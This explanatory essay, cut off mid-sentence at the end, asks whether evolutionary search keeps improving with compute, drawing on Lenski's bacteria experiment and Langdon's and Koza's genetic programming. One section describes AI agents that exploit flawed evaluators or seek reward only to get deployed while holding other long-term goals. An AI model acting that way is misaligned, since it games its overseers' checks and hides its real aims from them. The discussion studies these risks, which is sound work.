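# Whether evolutionary search keeps improving with compute, and what that implies for AI built by search

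## How evolutionary search works and what it means for it to saturate

Evolutionary search is a family of methods that produce programs, neural networks or other designs by repeated variation and selection. A computer makes altered copies of existing candidates, scores them, and keeps some as parents of the next batch. Engineers have used these methods since the 1960s, mostly on problems they could not solve directly. In many recent systems, a large language model writes the altered copies.

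For AI, it matters whether the results of evolutionary search keep improving as people use more computation ("compute") or level off. When the candidates are agents, things that act in a world, it also matters where their goals come from. According to an AI safety argument that connects these two questions, a stronger search is more likely to produce an agent whose goals no designer specified.

### The loop

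*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, names three ingredients of any evolutionary process: replication, variation and selection. In a computer, replication means copying a piece of data, called a candidate, and variation means changing the copy at random. Selection usually keeps or discards candidates based on a score called fitness. The evaluator is the program, simulator or test set that assigns the score, and an evaluation is one scoring of one candidate.

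In a simple example, each candidate is a string of eight bits, and its fitness is the number of ones. The search keeps one parent and copies it four times per generation, flipping each bit of each copy with probability one in eight. The fittest copy replaces the parent unless its fitness is lower than the parent's.

| Generation | Parent (fitness) | Children (fitness) | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01100010 (3) | 01100000 (2), 01110010 (4), 01100010 (3), 11000010 (3) | 01110010 |
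| 2 | 01110010 (4) | 01111010 (5), 00110010 (3), 01110011 (5), 01010010 (3) | 01110011, by a coin toss between the two fives |

Eight evaluations have raised fitness from 3 to 5. The loop can score a string but contains no description of a good one. Progress slows as fitness rises because fewer flips improve the string. At the start, five of the eight possible single flips were improvements. Now three are, and only one will be at seven ones and none at eight.

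Some researchers leave out the explicit score. They let digital organisms compete for processor time or memory, as Lehman and colleagues describe, and the ones that copy themselves persist. Fitness is then success at surviving and reproducing.

### The main families

A genetic algorithm evolves encoded candidates, such as these bit strings, and usually adds recombination, which splices two parents together. For example, joining the front half of 11110000 to the back half of 00001111 gives eight ones in a single step. Genetic programming applies the same idea to computer programs. Variation rewrites a piece of code, and the evaluator runs the result.

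An evolution strategy works on a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. Each step makes $N$ copies of $\theta$, adds a random perturbation $\epsilon_n$ to each copy, scores the copies, and moves $\theta$ towards the perturbations that did well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a study of the method on language models, gives the update as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left(r_1\epsilon_1 + r_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + r_N\epsilon_N\right),$$

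where $r_n$ is the normalised score of copy $n$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Quality-diversity search returns a collection of good solutions that behave differently from one another. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the researcher divides possible behaviours into cells, and an archive stores the best candidate found so far for each cell. For walking robots, the cells might be based on how much a robot uses each leg. The search then picks parents for new candidates from the archive. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, uses such an archive because a search for one best score can miss unusual solutions.

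Open-ended search has no final target. Its users want new and more complex things to keep appearing, and that wish is hard to pin down. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it through an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the artifact made at time $T$ after studying everything made up to time $t$. The system shows novelty if, wherever the observer stops studying, a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead:

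$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is learnable if more study always lowers the observer's expected loss, so that $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random static lacks novelty, because an observer eventually learns the distribution of the noise and then has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary, unrelated channel is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

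### What extra compute pays for

Someone with ten times the compute can run more generations, use larger populations, evaluate each candidate more thoroughly, or switch to a better source of variants. There is no reason to expect these to improve the results equally.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget of $C$ candidates into $T$ generations of $N$ children, so $C = T \times N$. With a fixed budget, more generations mean fewer children in each. At $T = 1$ no candidate inherits from another, and the search reduces to best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ independent candidates and keeps the best. Searching with inheritance can take far fewer evaluations. A random string of 100 bits is all ones about once in $10^{30}$ draws, while a search that keeps one parent and makes one child at a time needs roughly a thousand evaluations to reach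 that string.

Larger populations mostly save time. On the counting-ones task with strings of 10,000 bits or more, *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates* (2019) found that more children per generation meant fewer generations but more evaluations in total. The extra work is small at first. According to *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023), moderate increases in population size reduce the number of generations proportionally, but beyond a cut-off, total work rises significantly.

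The same trade-off appears in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it with 2 to 20 parallel threads on a problem about autocorrelation inequalities. The 20-thread runs beat the published record much sooner but used more language-model calls.

A separate choice is whether to run one long search or many short ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, gave three program-evolving systems up to 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. With a tenth of that budget, on a task of scheduling work for language-model servers, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A claim that a method "scales" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the extra compute is used, such as for longer runs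 or for more of them.

With a longer test or a finer simulation, the same budget covers fewer candidates, but lucky scores and loopholes become rarer. Recorded scores may even fall while the candidates get better.

Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models as sources of variants, a strong one and one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On the autocorrelation problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall. On a harder problem, constructing Nikodym sets in finite geometry, the stronger model found the most elaborate constructions, which the cheaper model never reached despite its extra calls.

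### Three shapes of curve

Suppose three searches all score 10 after a thousand evaluations (the numbers in this example are invented). If $n$ is the number of evaluations in thousands, the first search's score follows $14.1 - 4.1e^{-(n-1)/3}$, which has a ceiling of 14.1. The second grows logarithmically, as $10 + 4\log_{10} n$, and the third follows a power law, $10\,n^{0.146}$.

| Evaluations | Ceiling | Logarithmic | Power law |
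|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 4,000 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 100,000 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 14.1 | 22.0 | 27.4 |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 34.0 | 75.2 |

Up to 10,000 evaluations the curves stay within 0.4 of each other, a difference that random variation between runs would easily hide. The search with the ceiling is slightly ahead for most of that range. Only a much longer run separates them. Under logarithmic growth the score never stops rising, but each tenfold increase in effort adds the same 4 points, so every further point requires about 1.8 times the total effort. Under the power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the score by 1.4.

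Improvement that follows a power law can look as if it is reaching a ceiling. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining error, the success rate rises from 92 to 96, 98 and then 99 per cent. A plot of the success rate flattens, even though the error is still halving at each step. Plotting the error against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

### Where a ceiling comes from

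A search has saturated when more compute brings no measurable gain. A flat curve alone doesn't show why the gains stopped. The task itself may set the limit, as with the eight-bit string, where no string scores higher than eight ones. On a circle-packing problem, Oved and colleagues found that two systems finished at 2.6360 and 2.6358 after forty runs each, as you would expect if both were close to the best possible packing.

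On the server-scheduling task, by contrast, EvoX and OpenEvolve both stopped at 26.256 after forty runs. This was a limit of the two methods rather than the task, because a third system, AdaEvolve, reached 26.788 with the same language model and evaluator. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for evolution run by AI agents, reports a similar comparison, in which a baseline method levelled off quickly while the proposed one kept rising. That test covered only twelve steps, though, which is too few to tell which of the three shapes the rising curve has.

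The evaluator can stall a search too. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, gives a nearly correct arrangement no more credit than one that is far off. A score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful.

Finally, the measure that researchers report can mislead. Scores on a benchmark marked out of 100 stop at 100, however good the candidates are. A measure can also overstate progress, because the best score of $k$ noisy runs tends to rise with $k$ even if the method is no better.

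Several limits can cause a search to saturate at once. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA on a space of 25 billion task variants using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty of AdA's behaviour began to level off after about a month because of both the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

### Selection acts on behaviour

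An evaluator can measure what a candidate does but not why. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this point to a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning. One agent might aim at reward itself. Another might have a long-term goal and seek reward only because high-scoring agents get deployed. A third might have a collection of habits that happen to fit the training tasks. All three can earn top scores, so which one emerges depends on other factors, namely which motivations are simple to represent, which need the least reasoning, and which were present before selection began. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that agents that behave identically in training can act very differently once deployed. It also acknowledges a large omission, the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motivations.

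Score exploitation means earning high fitness in a way the designer did not intend, through a flaw in the evaluator. It does not require the evolved system to have a goal. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, scored them on average ground speed and got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Extra compute can expose such flaws. In a database task set by Oved and colleagues, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced programs that scheduled only one of 100 transactions and scored about four times the best earlier result. At that rate, a single run would have had a one-in-twenty chance of exposing the flaw.

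An unspecified goal is one that an agent acts on although no designer wrote it down or chose it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how such goals can arise even when the reward is perfectly specified. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a grid world. Agents earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught them. They could pick up shields for protection, but shields earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so the goals "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to nearly the same behaviour. In test episodes of 200 steps, the monsters were often all destroyed, but the agents kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have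 this problem.

The remedies therefore differ. Repairing the evaluator stops score exploitation, but the score in the grid world had no flaw to repair, and more varied training fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues also say an agent has a "goal" if its behaviour can be viewed as pursuing something, without claiming that the agent represents that goal internally. Worries about AI often assume more than that. Natural selection shaped people for reproduction, but people plan for other ends, and LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* describes the fear that a trained model could likewise be an optimizer itself.

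### Gradient descent and evolution in current AI

Developers train today's leading AI models mainly by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjusts all the weights together. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) calls this the usual practice for language models, and finds that training one from scratch with evolution strategies takes large populations. Evolution strategies are more competitive in fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of weights this way and outperformed established reinforcement learning methods on several measures.

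Evolutionary results are limited evidence about leading models, which are trained by gradient descent. Random variation lacks the weight-by-weight information that a gradient supplies, so a compute curve for one method is poor evidence about the other. The point about goals carries over better, since reinforcement learning also rewards behaviour whatever the motive behind it. Developers mostly use evolutionary search to improve the code and systems that their models depend on. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, used algorithms from AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling, hardware design and the training of AI models.

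## Bacteria and computer programs left to evolve for tens of thousands of generations

Slow improvement looks the same as a ceiling in a short run, but two lines of research have gone on long enough to help tell them apart. The microbiologist Richard Lenski began evolving bacteria in flasks in 1988. His experiment prompted William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, to try the same with computer programs, in some cases for a million generations.

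### The bacterial experiment

Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, six from each of two strains that differ only in a harmless marker. As Lenski (2017) explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, the bacteria reproduce asexually and new mutations supply all the variation. Every day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The cells multiply a hundredfold, then run out of glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. This growth takes about 6.6 doublings a day, so each population goes through about 2,400 generations a year in an almost constant environment.

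Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample of each population. The frozen cells remain viable, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. The marker makes one side's colonies red and the other's white on a test plate, and counts before and after the competition show how much each side grew. If $A$ is the number of ancestral cells and $E$ the number of evolved cells, relative fitness is

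$$w = \frac{\ln(E_{\text{end}}/E_{\text{start}})}{\ln(A_{\text{end}}/A_{\text{start}})}.$$

After 50,000 generations, a typical population had a fitness of about 1.7. If a flask starts with equal numbers of ancestral and evolved cells and the total grows a hundredfold, the ancestors multiply about 21-fold and the evolved cells about 179-fold. The fitness figure describes only performance in competition. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that the evolved populations, grown alone, yield fewer (though larger) cells than the ancestor, and that many people misread the figure as faster growth in isolation.

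### Two curves and a test

Fitness rose in large steps during the first 2,000 generations or so and then much more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One has a ceiling:

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431},$$

where $t$ is the number of generations. The fraction $t/(t+4431)$ approaches 1 as $t$ grows, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007. Half of the total gain arrives by generation 4,431. The other curve is a power law with no ceiling:

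$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}.$$

At generation 40,000, the bracketed term in the power law equals 207, so fitness is $207^{0.095}$, or 1.660. At generation 60,000, the term equals 310 and fitness is 1.725.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.486 | 1.457 |
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |
| 600,000 | 1.696 | 2.146 |

Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the ceiling curve implies a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent and the power law 3.9 per cent. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested these predictions in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, running more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. They left out one population that had evolved to feed on a second chemical in the flask and two that no longer formed reliably countable colonies. They used a strain from generation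 40,000 as the opponent because small differences are easier to measure between closely matched competitors. This meant comparing gains in fitness rather than absolute levels.

All nine populations improved in both halves of the period, and the average gain was 5.1 per cent. This is far above the 1.3 per cent predicted by the ceiling curve and a little above the power law's prediction, by a margin that chance would produce about 3.5 per cent of the time. The team found no slowdown within the period, as fitness rose 2.4 per cent in the first 10,000 generations and 2.7 per cent in the second, but the measurements were too noisy to reveal the small slowdown that the power law implies.

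The test rules out a ceiling at 1.70 but not every ceiling, since a curve that approaches a higher limit more slowly could fit the same points. Still, when Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the curve with a ceiling predicted values that were too low.

Fitness can rise very slowly even without a ceiling. At large $t$ the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, so ten times as many generations multiply fitness by $10^{0.095}$, or about 1.24. Going from generation 60,000 to 600,000 would take more than two centuries in Lenski's laboratory. Doubling the fitness reached at generation 60,000 would take nearly 1,500 times as many generations as the first 60,000, or roughly 36,000 years. Because the rise is so slow, the lack of a ceiling is physically plausible. According to Lenski and colleagues,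 even after millions more generations along the curve, the bacteria would grow only as fast as some other species already do.

### Slowing down without stopping

Differentiating the power law gives the speed of improvement at any level of fitness:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx 0.00049\,w^{-9.5}.$$

By generation 60,000, the populations were improving at about 1/180 of their initial rate. The rate keeps falling as fitness rises but never reaches zero.

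Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived a curve of this kind from two processes that biologists have observed in the flasks. One is clonal interference, or competition between helpful mutations. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so two helpful mutations that arise in different cells cannot combine in one descendant. Their lineages compete, and one usually dies out. The other process is diminishing returns, in which the same mutation tends to help a fit cell less than an unfit one. Later mutations therefore bring smaller advantages and take longer to spread, which leaves more time for a rival to appear. These processes can slow improvement even if helpful mutations never run out.

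A larger supply of mutations helps less than one might expect. Six of the twelve populations evolved faults that raised their mutation rates roughly a hundredfold. Lenski and colleagues tested nine populations, including three of these six, and those three had the highest fitness at every time point. Yet the fitness of a typical pair of the nine differed by only several per cent. Most of the extra variation was probably wasted, because a high mutation rate also loads a population with harmful changes.

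One population seems to be stuck. It had the lowest fitness of the nine, so it should have improved fastest if diminishing returns were the only factor, but it gained only 2.5 per cent over the 20,000 generations, the least of any. This population had unusually many mutations caused by a piece of DNA that copies itself into new places in the genome. Such insertions tend to disable genes, which may have prevented finer adjustments, though Lenski and colleagues call this a conjecture.

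The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use in the presence of oxygen. At around generation 31,000, one population began to grow on it. None of the other eleven had done so by generation 66,000, even though billions of mutations had occurred in each by then. The ability depended on a DNA rearrangement that switched on a transporter gene, and efficient growth also required certain other mutations. The fitted curves exclude this population from the time it began to grow on citrate. They describe how fast bacteria get better at competing for glucose, so they are little help in predicting when a new ability will appear.

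### Whether the measure of fitness matters

The formula for $w$ divides one growth figure by another. Kokko objects to this, since the result is undefined if the ancestor merely holds steady and negative if the winner grows while the loser shrinks. Those failures don't arise in Lenski's flasks, where both sides normally grow, but a subtler problem might. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) compared the ratio, which measures advantage per generation of the ancestor, with the difference

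$$\ln(E_{\text{end}}/E_{\text{start}}) - \ln(A_{\text{end}}/A_{\text{start}}),$$

which measures advantage per daily cycle.

The difference and the ratio can rank evolved strains in opposite orders. In an invented example, one strain has a logarithmic growth of 5.0 while the ancestor competing with it has 3.0, and a second strain has 5.5 while the ancestor has 3.4. The second strain has the larger difference (2.1 versus 2.0), but the first has the larger ratio (1.67 versus 1.62). The ancestor's growth can vary because it shares its food with the evolved strain, so a strain that uses more glucose per new cell leaves less for the ancestor.

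Whether evolution appears to level off can depend on the choice between the difference and the ratio. Fink and Manhart simulated a population that starts growing sooner after each transfer, then reaches a maximum growth rate, while getting less and less biomass from its food. The difference levelled off early, but the ratio kept rising because the population left less food for the ancestor, whose growth is the ratio's denominator.

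Fink and Manhart reanalysed real data from Lenski's experiment, using the competitions between the ancestor and all twelve populations, and found the same long-term rise with both measures. The choice of measure did change the ranking of the populations at almost every time point, including which one was fittest overall. The finding of continued improvement therefore does not depend on using the ratio, but the lead of the high-mutation populations might.

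The choice of measure also has little effect on the rate of return. In an evenly mixed flask that grows a hundredfold, the power law implies that the difference would rise by a factor of about 1.28 between generations 60,000 and 600,000, compared with 1.24 for the ratio.

### A million generations of programs

Langdon's first long runs used trees, the form of genetic programming that John Koza popularised in the 1990s. In a tree for $x \times x + 1$, the addition is at the top, called the root, and gives the final answer. The multiplication and the 1 are one level down, and the two copies of $x$ are below the multiplication. Recombination, or crossover, replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another.

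Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, set the trees a logic problem with six true-or-false inputs. The inputs have only 64 possible combinations, so the maximum score is 64. In a typical run of 500 trees, every tree had that score by generation 312. Langdon continued some runs to 100,000 generations, but fitness could not rise once a population had a perfect score.

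To remove that limit, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, used a problem with a continuous score. The trees had to approximate the polynomial $x^6 - 2x^4 + x^2$ at 48 points, and the score was the average error. Langdon and Banzhaf set no limit on program size other than the computer's memory, and shrank the population to allow longer runs and larger trees.

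| Population | Runs | Generations reached | New best scores per run | Final error, best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 | 0.000000001 and 0.0007 |
| 500 | 6 | 23,937 to 111,582 | 664 to 5,852 | 0.0001 and 0.034 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,251 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 | 0.003 and 0.047 |

The larger populations were still improving, by smaller and smaller amounts, when they ran out of space. Even one of the tiny populations produced a better program at generation 752,071, a tree of 13 million nodes (operations, inputs and constants).

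However, the four runs that completed a million generations were among the worst, with 3 to 11 improvements each. One of them stopped improving by generation 19, after which its best trees returned 0.077 for every input. Trees that came close on more of the points had appeared earlier in the run but died out because their average error was higher than a constant's.

That run used 48 million evaluations. The first of the runs with 4,000 trees used about 25 million, over 6,370 generations, and ended with an error about 700 times smaller. Large trees take more compute to evaluate than small ones, so this is only a rough comparison of compute. Still, it shows that the number of generations alone is a poor predictor of the final error. A population of 48 can easily settle on a poor solution and lose the variants that might have led to a better one.

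*Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) reports later runs that again evolved polynomial-fitting trees, for up to a million generations. The programs grew to more than two billion instructions, nested 20,000 levels deep. Langdon and Banzhaf saw continued innovation but found that the depth of the programs limited it.

### Bloat and convergence

Two billion instructions are far more than a program needs to compute $x^6 - 2x^4 + x^2$. Growth in program size without a matching gain in performance is called bloat, and it occurs in nearly all of these runs. At generation 400 of a typical logic run, one perfect program had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected the output.

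Useless code is easy to make, because combining an input with its opposite through AND always gives 0. If that 0 feeds another AND, the result is 0 whatever the other input is, so even an enormous branch that computes the other input can change without affecting the program. Langdon found that constants of this kind came to surround a small core of working code near the root. In one typical run, 99.6 per cent of children differed from their parent only in code beneath a constant.

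The fitness score did not reward size, but selection still favoured larger trees. Crossover cuts trees at random points. In a large tree the cut almost always lands in useless code, so the child works as well as its parent, whereas in a smaller tree it is more likely to hit useful code. Of the parents that supplied the root of a damaged child, 90 per cent were smaller than average. Small trees therefore leave fewer successful descendants, and the average size gradually rises.

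The same protection eventually weakens selection. When almost every child works exactly like its parent, the whole population can converge on one score, and the computer then picks parents at random. In one polynomial run with 500 trees, all had identical fitness in 30 per cent of generations. At that point, tree size also stops tending to increase and begins to vary randomly. Langdon estimated that bloat should stop when trees reach roughly the population size multiplied by the size of the working core. For populations of 50 this gave about 25,000 nodes, and across ten long runs the median of the average size was 42,507.

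### Why changes deep in a program disappear

Most operations lose information because many different inputs lead to the same output, and constants are an extreme case. A sum of 8, for example, could come from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6. A change deep inside a tree has to pass through every operation between it and the root, and it may vanish at any of them. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation.

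In ordinary computer arithmetic, rounding is a common reason that a change inside a program doesn't affect its output. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) tested whether rounding was the whole explanation by using whole numbers, which the computer handles exactly. He evolved ten large programs to produce the Fibonacci sequence, then replaced the value at each point in each program with a random number, on each of 20 test cases. Of the 9,743,720 disruptions, 99.7 per cent left the output unchanged.

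The share of disruptions that persisted fell exponentially with depth. After $d$ levels it was between $e^{-d/3}$ and $e^{-d/5}$, depending on the program, so between 0.1 and 2 per cent remained after 20 levels. Adding 1 to a value had much the same effect as replacing it with a random number, so bigger changes would not solve the problem.

In these programs, most of the disruptions that Langdon could trace to a single stopping point ended at a function that looks up the program's earlier answers and returns a default when the request is invalid. The exact rates probably don't carry over to other languages, but the general pattern seems to. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) built polynomials at random, without evolution, from as many as 750,000 additions and multiplications. Even with 1,501 test cases, deep changes seldom affected the score.

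This is a serious obstacle for an evolutionary search, because selection can't act on a change that doesn't affect the output. It also means that long runs need less computation. If the computer can tell that a change's effect has died out before reaching the root, it can copy the parent's score and skip the rest of the evaluation. In the Fibonacci runs, this shortcut cut the work by a factor of 27 to 41. Part of the speed of these experiments therefore comes from changes that contribute nothing to the search, so a count of generations, or of nominal operations per second, overstates its progress.

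### Late improvements in linear programs

Langdon has since tried programs that are lists of instructions for reading and writing a small set of stored values. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026), he describes evolving these programs for up to 100,000 generations to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic time series. The programs grew to as many as 4 million instructions, and typical runs still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages.

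Long, fit programs of this kind were also robust to crossover and mutation, though the details differed from those of the trees. Almost all of their instructions moved information between the stored values without losing any. The program as a whole still lost information, until about as much remained as the correct answers contain.

Hundreds of late improvements show that the search had not stopped, but a count doesn't measure how large each improvement was. If every improvement removed half as much error as the one before, the improvements could continue forever while the total error removed approached a fixed limit. Lenski's data are more informative because his team measured the size of the gains and tested two curves against them.

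### Keeping code close to its environment

If depth hides changes from selection, one answer is to keep programs shallow. In *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), Langdon proposes building a large system from many small programs placed side by side, somewhat like the membranes inside a cell. Gaps between the programs would carry data quickly and with little processing, so little information would be lost. Most mutation sites would then lie within 10 to 100 levels of the environment, meaning the inputs and tests that determine fitness. Langdon (2024) calls the design a "mangrove" architecture and compares it with the practice of software companies, which prefer to test small modules separately because a fault deep in a complete system may never show in its output.

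The measurements of failed disruption propagation are good evidence that depth makes programs harder to improve, but there is less evidence that dividing a program into many small ones solves the problem. *Evolving Open Complexity* illustrates this design with 1,300 small programs, on average about nine levels high, but includes no experiment comparing it with one deep program given the same compute. Langdon (2023) evolved groups of trees joined by high-precision connections and found that, with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, trees improved most readily at depths of 10 to 100. But the groups still lost some information, and changes deep within the trees still had no effect. The populations also converged early, possibly on poor solutions. Thousands of small improvements followed, some of them in member trees that had become bloated, so dividing a system into parts does not by itself keep the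 parts small.

Making changes visible also has drawbacks. If every mutation altered the whole system's behaviour, most children would be broken, and Langdon accepts that the design must reduce robustness without producing chaos. The design also needs many more tests, placed close to the code they check. Someone has to write those tests, which moves part of the difficulty from the search to the evaluator.

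## Genetic programming on computers that became 13,900 times faster

Lenski and Langdon kept the task fixed and ran more generations. John Koza's group at Stanford instead gave genetic programming harder tasks as its computers got faster. Between 1987 and 2002, the group used five machines, the last 13,900 times as fast as the first. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) compares the group's results with this growth and concludes that genetic programming can produce better results when given more computing power.

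### Five machines and one very long run

Koza measures computing power in petacycles per day. A petacycle is $10^{15}$ ticks of a processor's clock.

| Machine | Years | Petacycles per day | Speed relative to the LISP machine | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 1 | 0 |
| Transtech, 64 nodes | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 |
| Parsytec, 64 nodes | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 204 | 12 |
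| Alpha, 70 nodes | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 1,481 | 2 |
| Pentium II, 1,000 nodes | 2000–2002 | 30 | 13,900 | 12 |

A typical run on the Pentium machine lasted 3.4 days. In 2002 the group let runs continue for about 29 days. Koza counts this as another roughly tenfold increase in computation, for a total of about 130,000-fold, though it came from longer runs rather than faster hardware. A run of this length uses about 860 petacycles and would have taken the LISP machine almost 1,100 years.

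The long runs produced two inventions involving industrial controllers, the devices that hold a motor or furnace at a chosen setting. One was a set of rules for tuning the standard type of controller, and the other was three controllers of a different type. Both outperformed established tuning rules, and the researchers received a US patent covering them in 2005.

### What counted as human-competitive

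Koza calls a result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria. For example, it might match a patented invention, equal a result that a scientific journal once accepted as new, solve a problem of "indisputable difficulty", or perform as well as people in a contest. By 2010 he knew of 76 such results from genetic programming, in fields including antennas, lenses, quantum algorithms and robot football. His group had produced 28 of them on the five machines.

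The standard is generous in that a result can qualify by matching what people achieved long ago, even if engineers have since done better. One example is the group's low-pass filter from 1996.

A low-pass filter lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. The group wanted one that would pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz and suppress those above 2,000 Hz. Each candidate was a program for building a circuit, with instructions such as "insert a capacitor here" or "split this wire into two parallel branches". Running the program produced a list of parts and connections. A simulator then calculated the circuit's response, and fitness depended on how close that response came to the specification. The instructions contained no rules of thumb about filter design.

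The best circuit in the first, random generation had one working part, a capacitor between the signal wire and ground. Capacitors conduct high frequencies better than low ones, so this one drained away some of the unwanted high frequencies. According to Koza, the best early candidates usually have very few working parts. A random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors would filter well only if all four had suitable positions and compatible values, which almost never happens by chance. A single capacitor filters badly, but later generations can improve on it.

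The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs. Each rung had a capacitor to ground, like the original one, and an inductor in the signal wire to impede high frequencies. Each time the frequency doubles, well above the cut-off, one capacitor halves the output, while a ladder of fourteen parts cuts it by a factor of about $2^{14}$, or 16,000. A ladder also suits a search that works by small changes, because adding a rung can improve the filter without redesigning the rest.

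This circuit infringes a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917, so it counts as human-competitive even though the design was almost eighty years old. Most of the group's later matches differed from the patented designs. Genetic programming met the specifications of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and of six patented lens systems, but infringed only one patent in each set. Koza's explanation is that a patent describes just one of the many designs that usually meet a specification.

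### Whether the compute caused the progress

Koza arranges the results in a sequence, roughly one step for each tenfold increase in computing power: toy problems, human-competitive results unrelated to patents, inventions patented in the twentieth century, inventions patented in the twenty-first, and new patentable inventions. He says this progression "demonstrates" that genetic programming can exploit faster computers.

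Faster computers made some of the results possible. The runs that matched the six circuits patented after 2000 lasted 80 hours and used about 100 petacycles each. On the LISP machine, one such run would have taken about 127 years.

That is a weaker claim than that compute drove the progress, because much else changed in those fifteen years, including the group's methods. For instance, the group began by evolving a circuit's parts and connections, and later added their physical layout. Koza also notes that many human-competitive results share two design choices: programs that grow a structure from a simple starting point, as in the filter, and building blocks that engineers in the field already use. Better methods might have produced some of the later results on an earlier machine.

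The group also chose its own problems. If researchers attempt harder problems whenever they get a faster machine, difficulty and speed will rise together, however efficiently the search uses the extra compute. A cleaner test would run the same program on the same problem with different amounts of compute. The 29-day runs come closest because they used the same machine as the shorter ones, but Koza compares them with the group's typical runs, not with shorter attempts at the same controllers.

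The scale is also a problem, because a patent's date is a poor measure of how hard the invention is to find. A circuit from 2001 may be easier to match than one from 1936. Even if the five categories are in the right order, the distances between them are unknown, so the results can't distinguish a power law from logarithmic growth or from a curve nearing a ceiling. Progress looks logarithmic, at one category per tenfold increase in computing power, only because Koza divided the results into about as many categories as there were tenfold increases.

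Koza acknowledges some of these problems. He warns that a cycle does different amounts of work on different machines, and that for most of the results, the simulators, not genetic programming, used most of the computer time. His more careful claim, that results and computing power are "broadly correlated", is about as strong as the record supports.

### Results per petacycle

The number of results allows a rough calculation that avoids the five categories. Suppose that the Parsytec machine ran continuously for five years and the Pentium machine for two. The petacycles spent per human-competitive result were then

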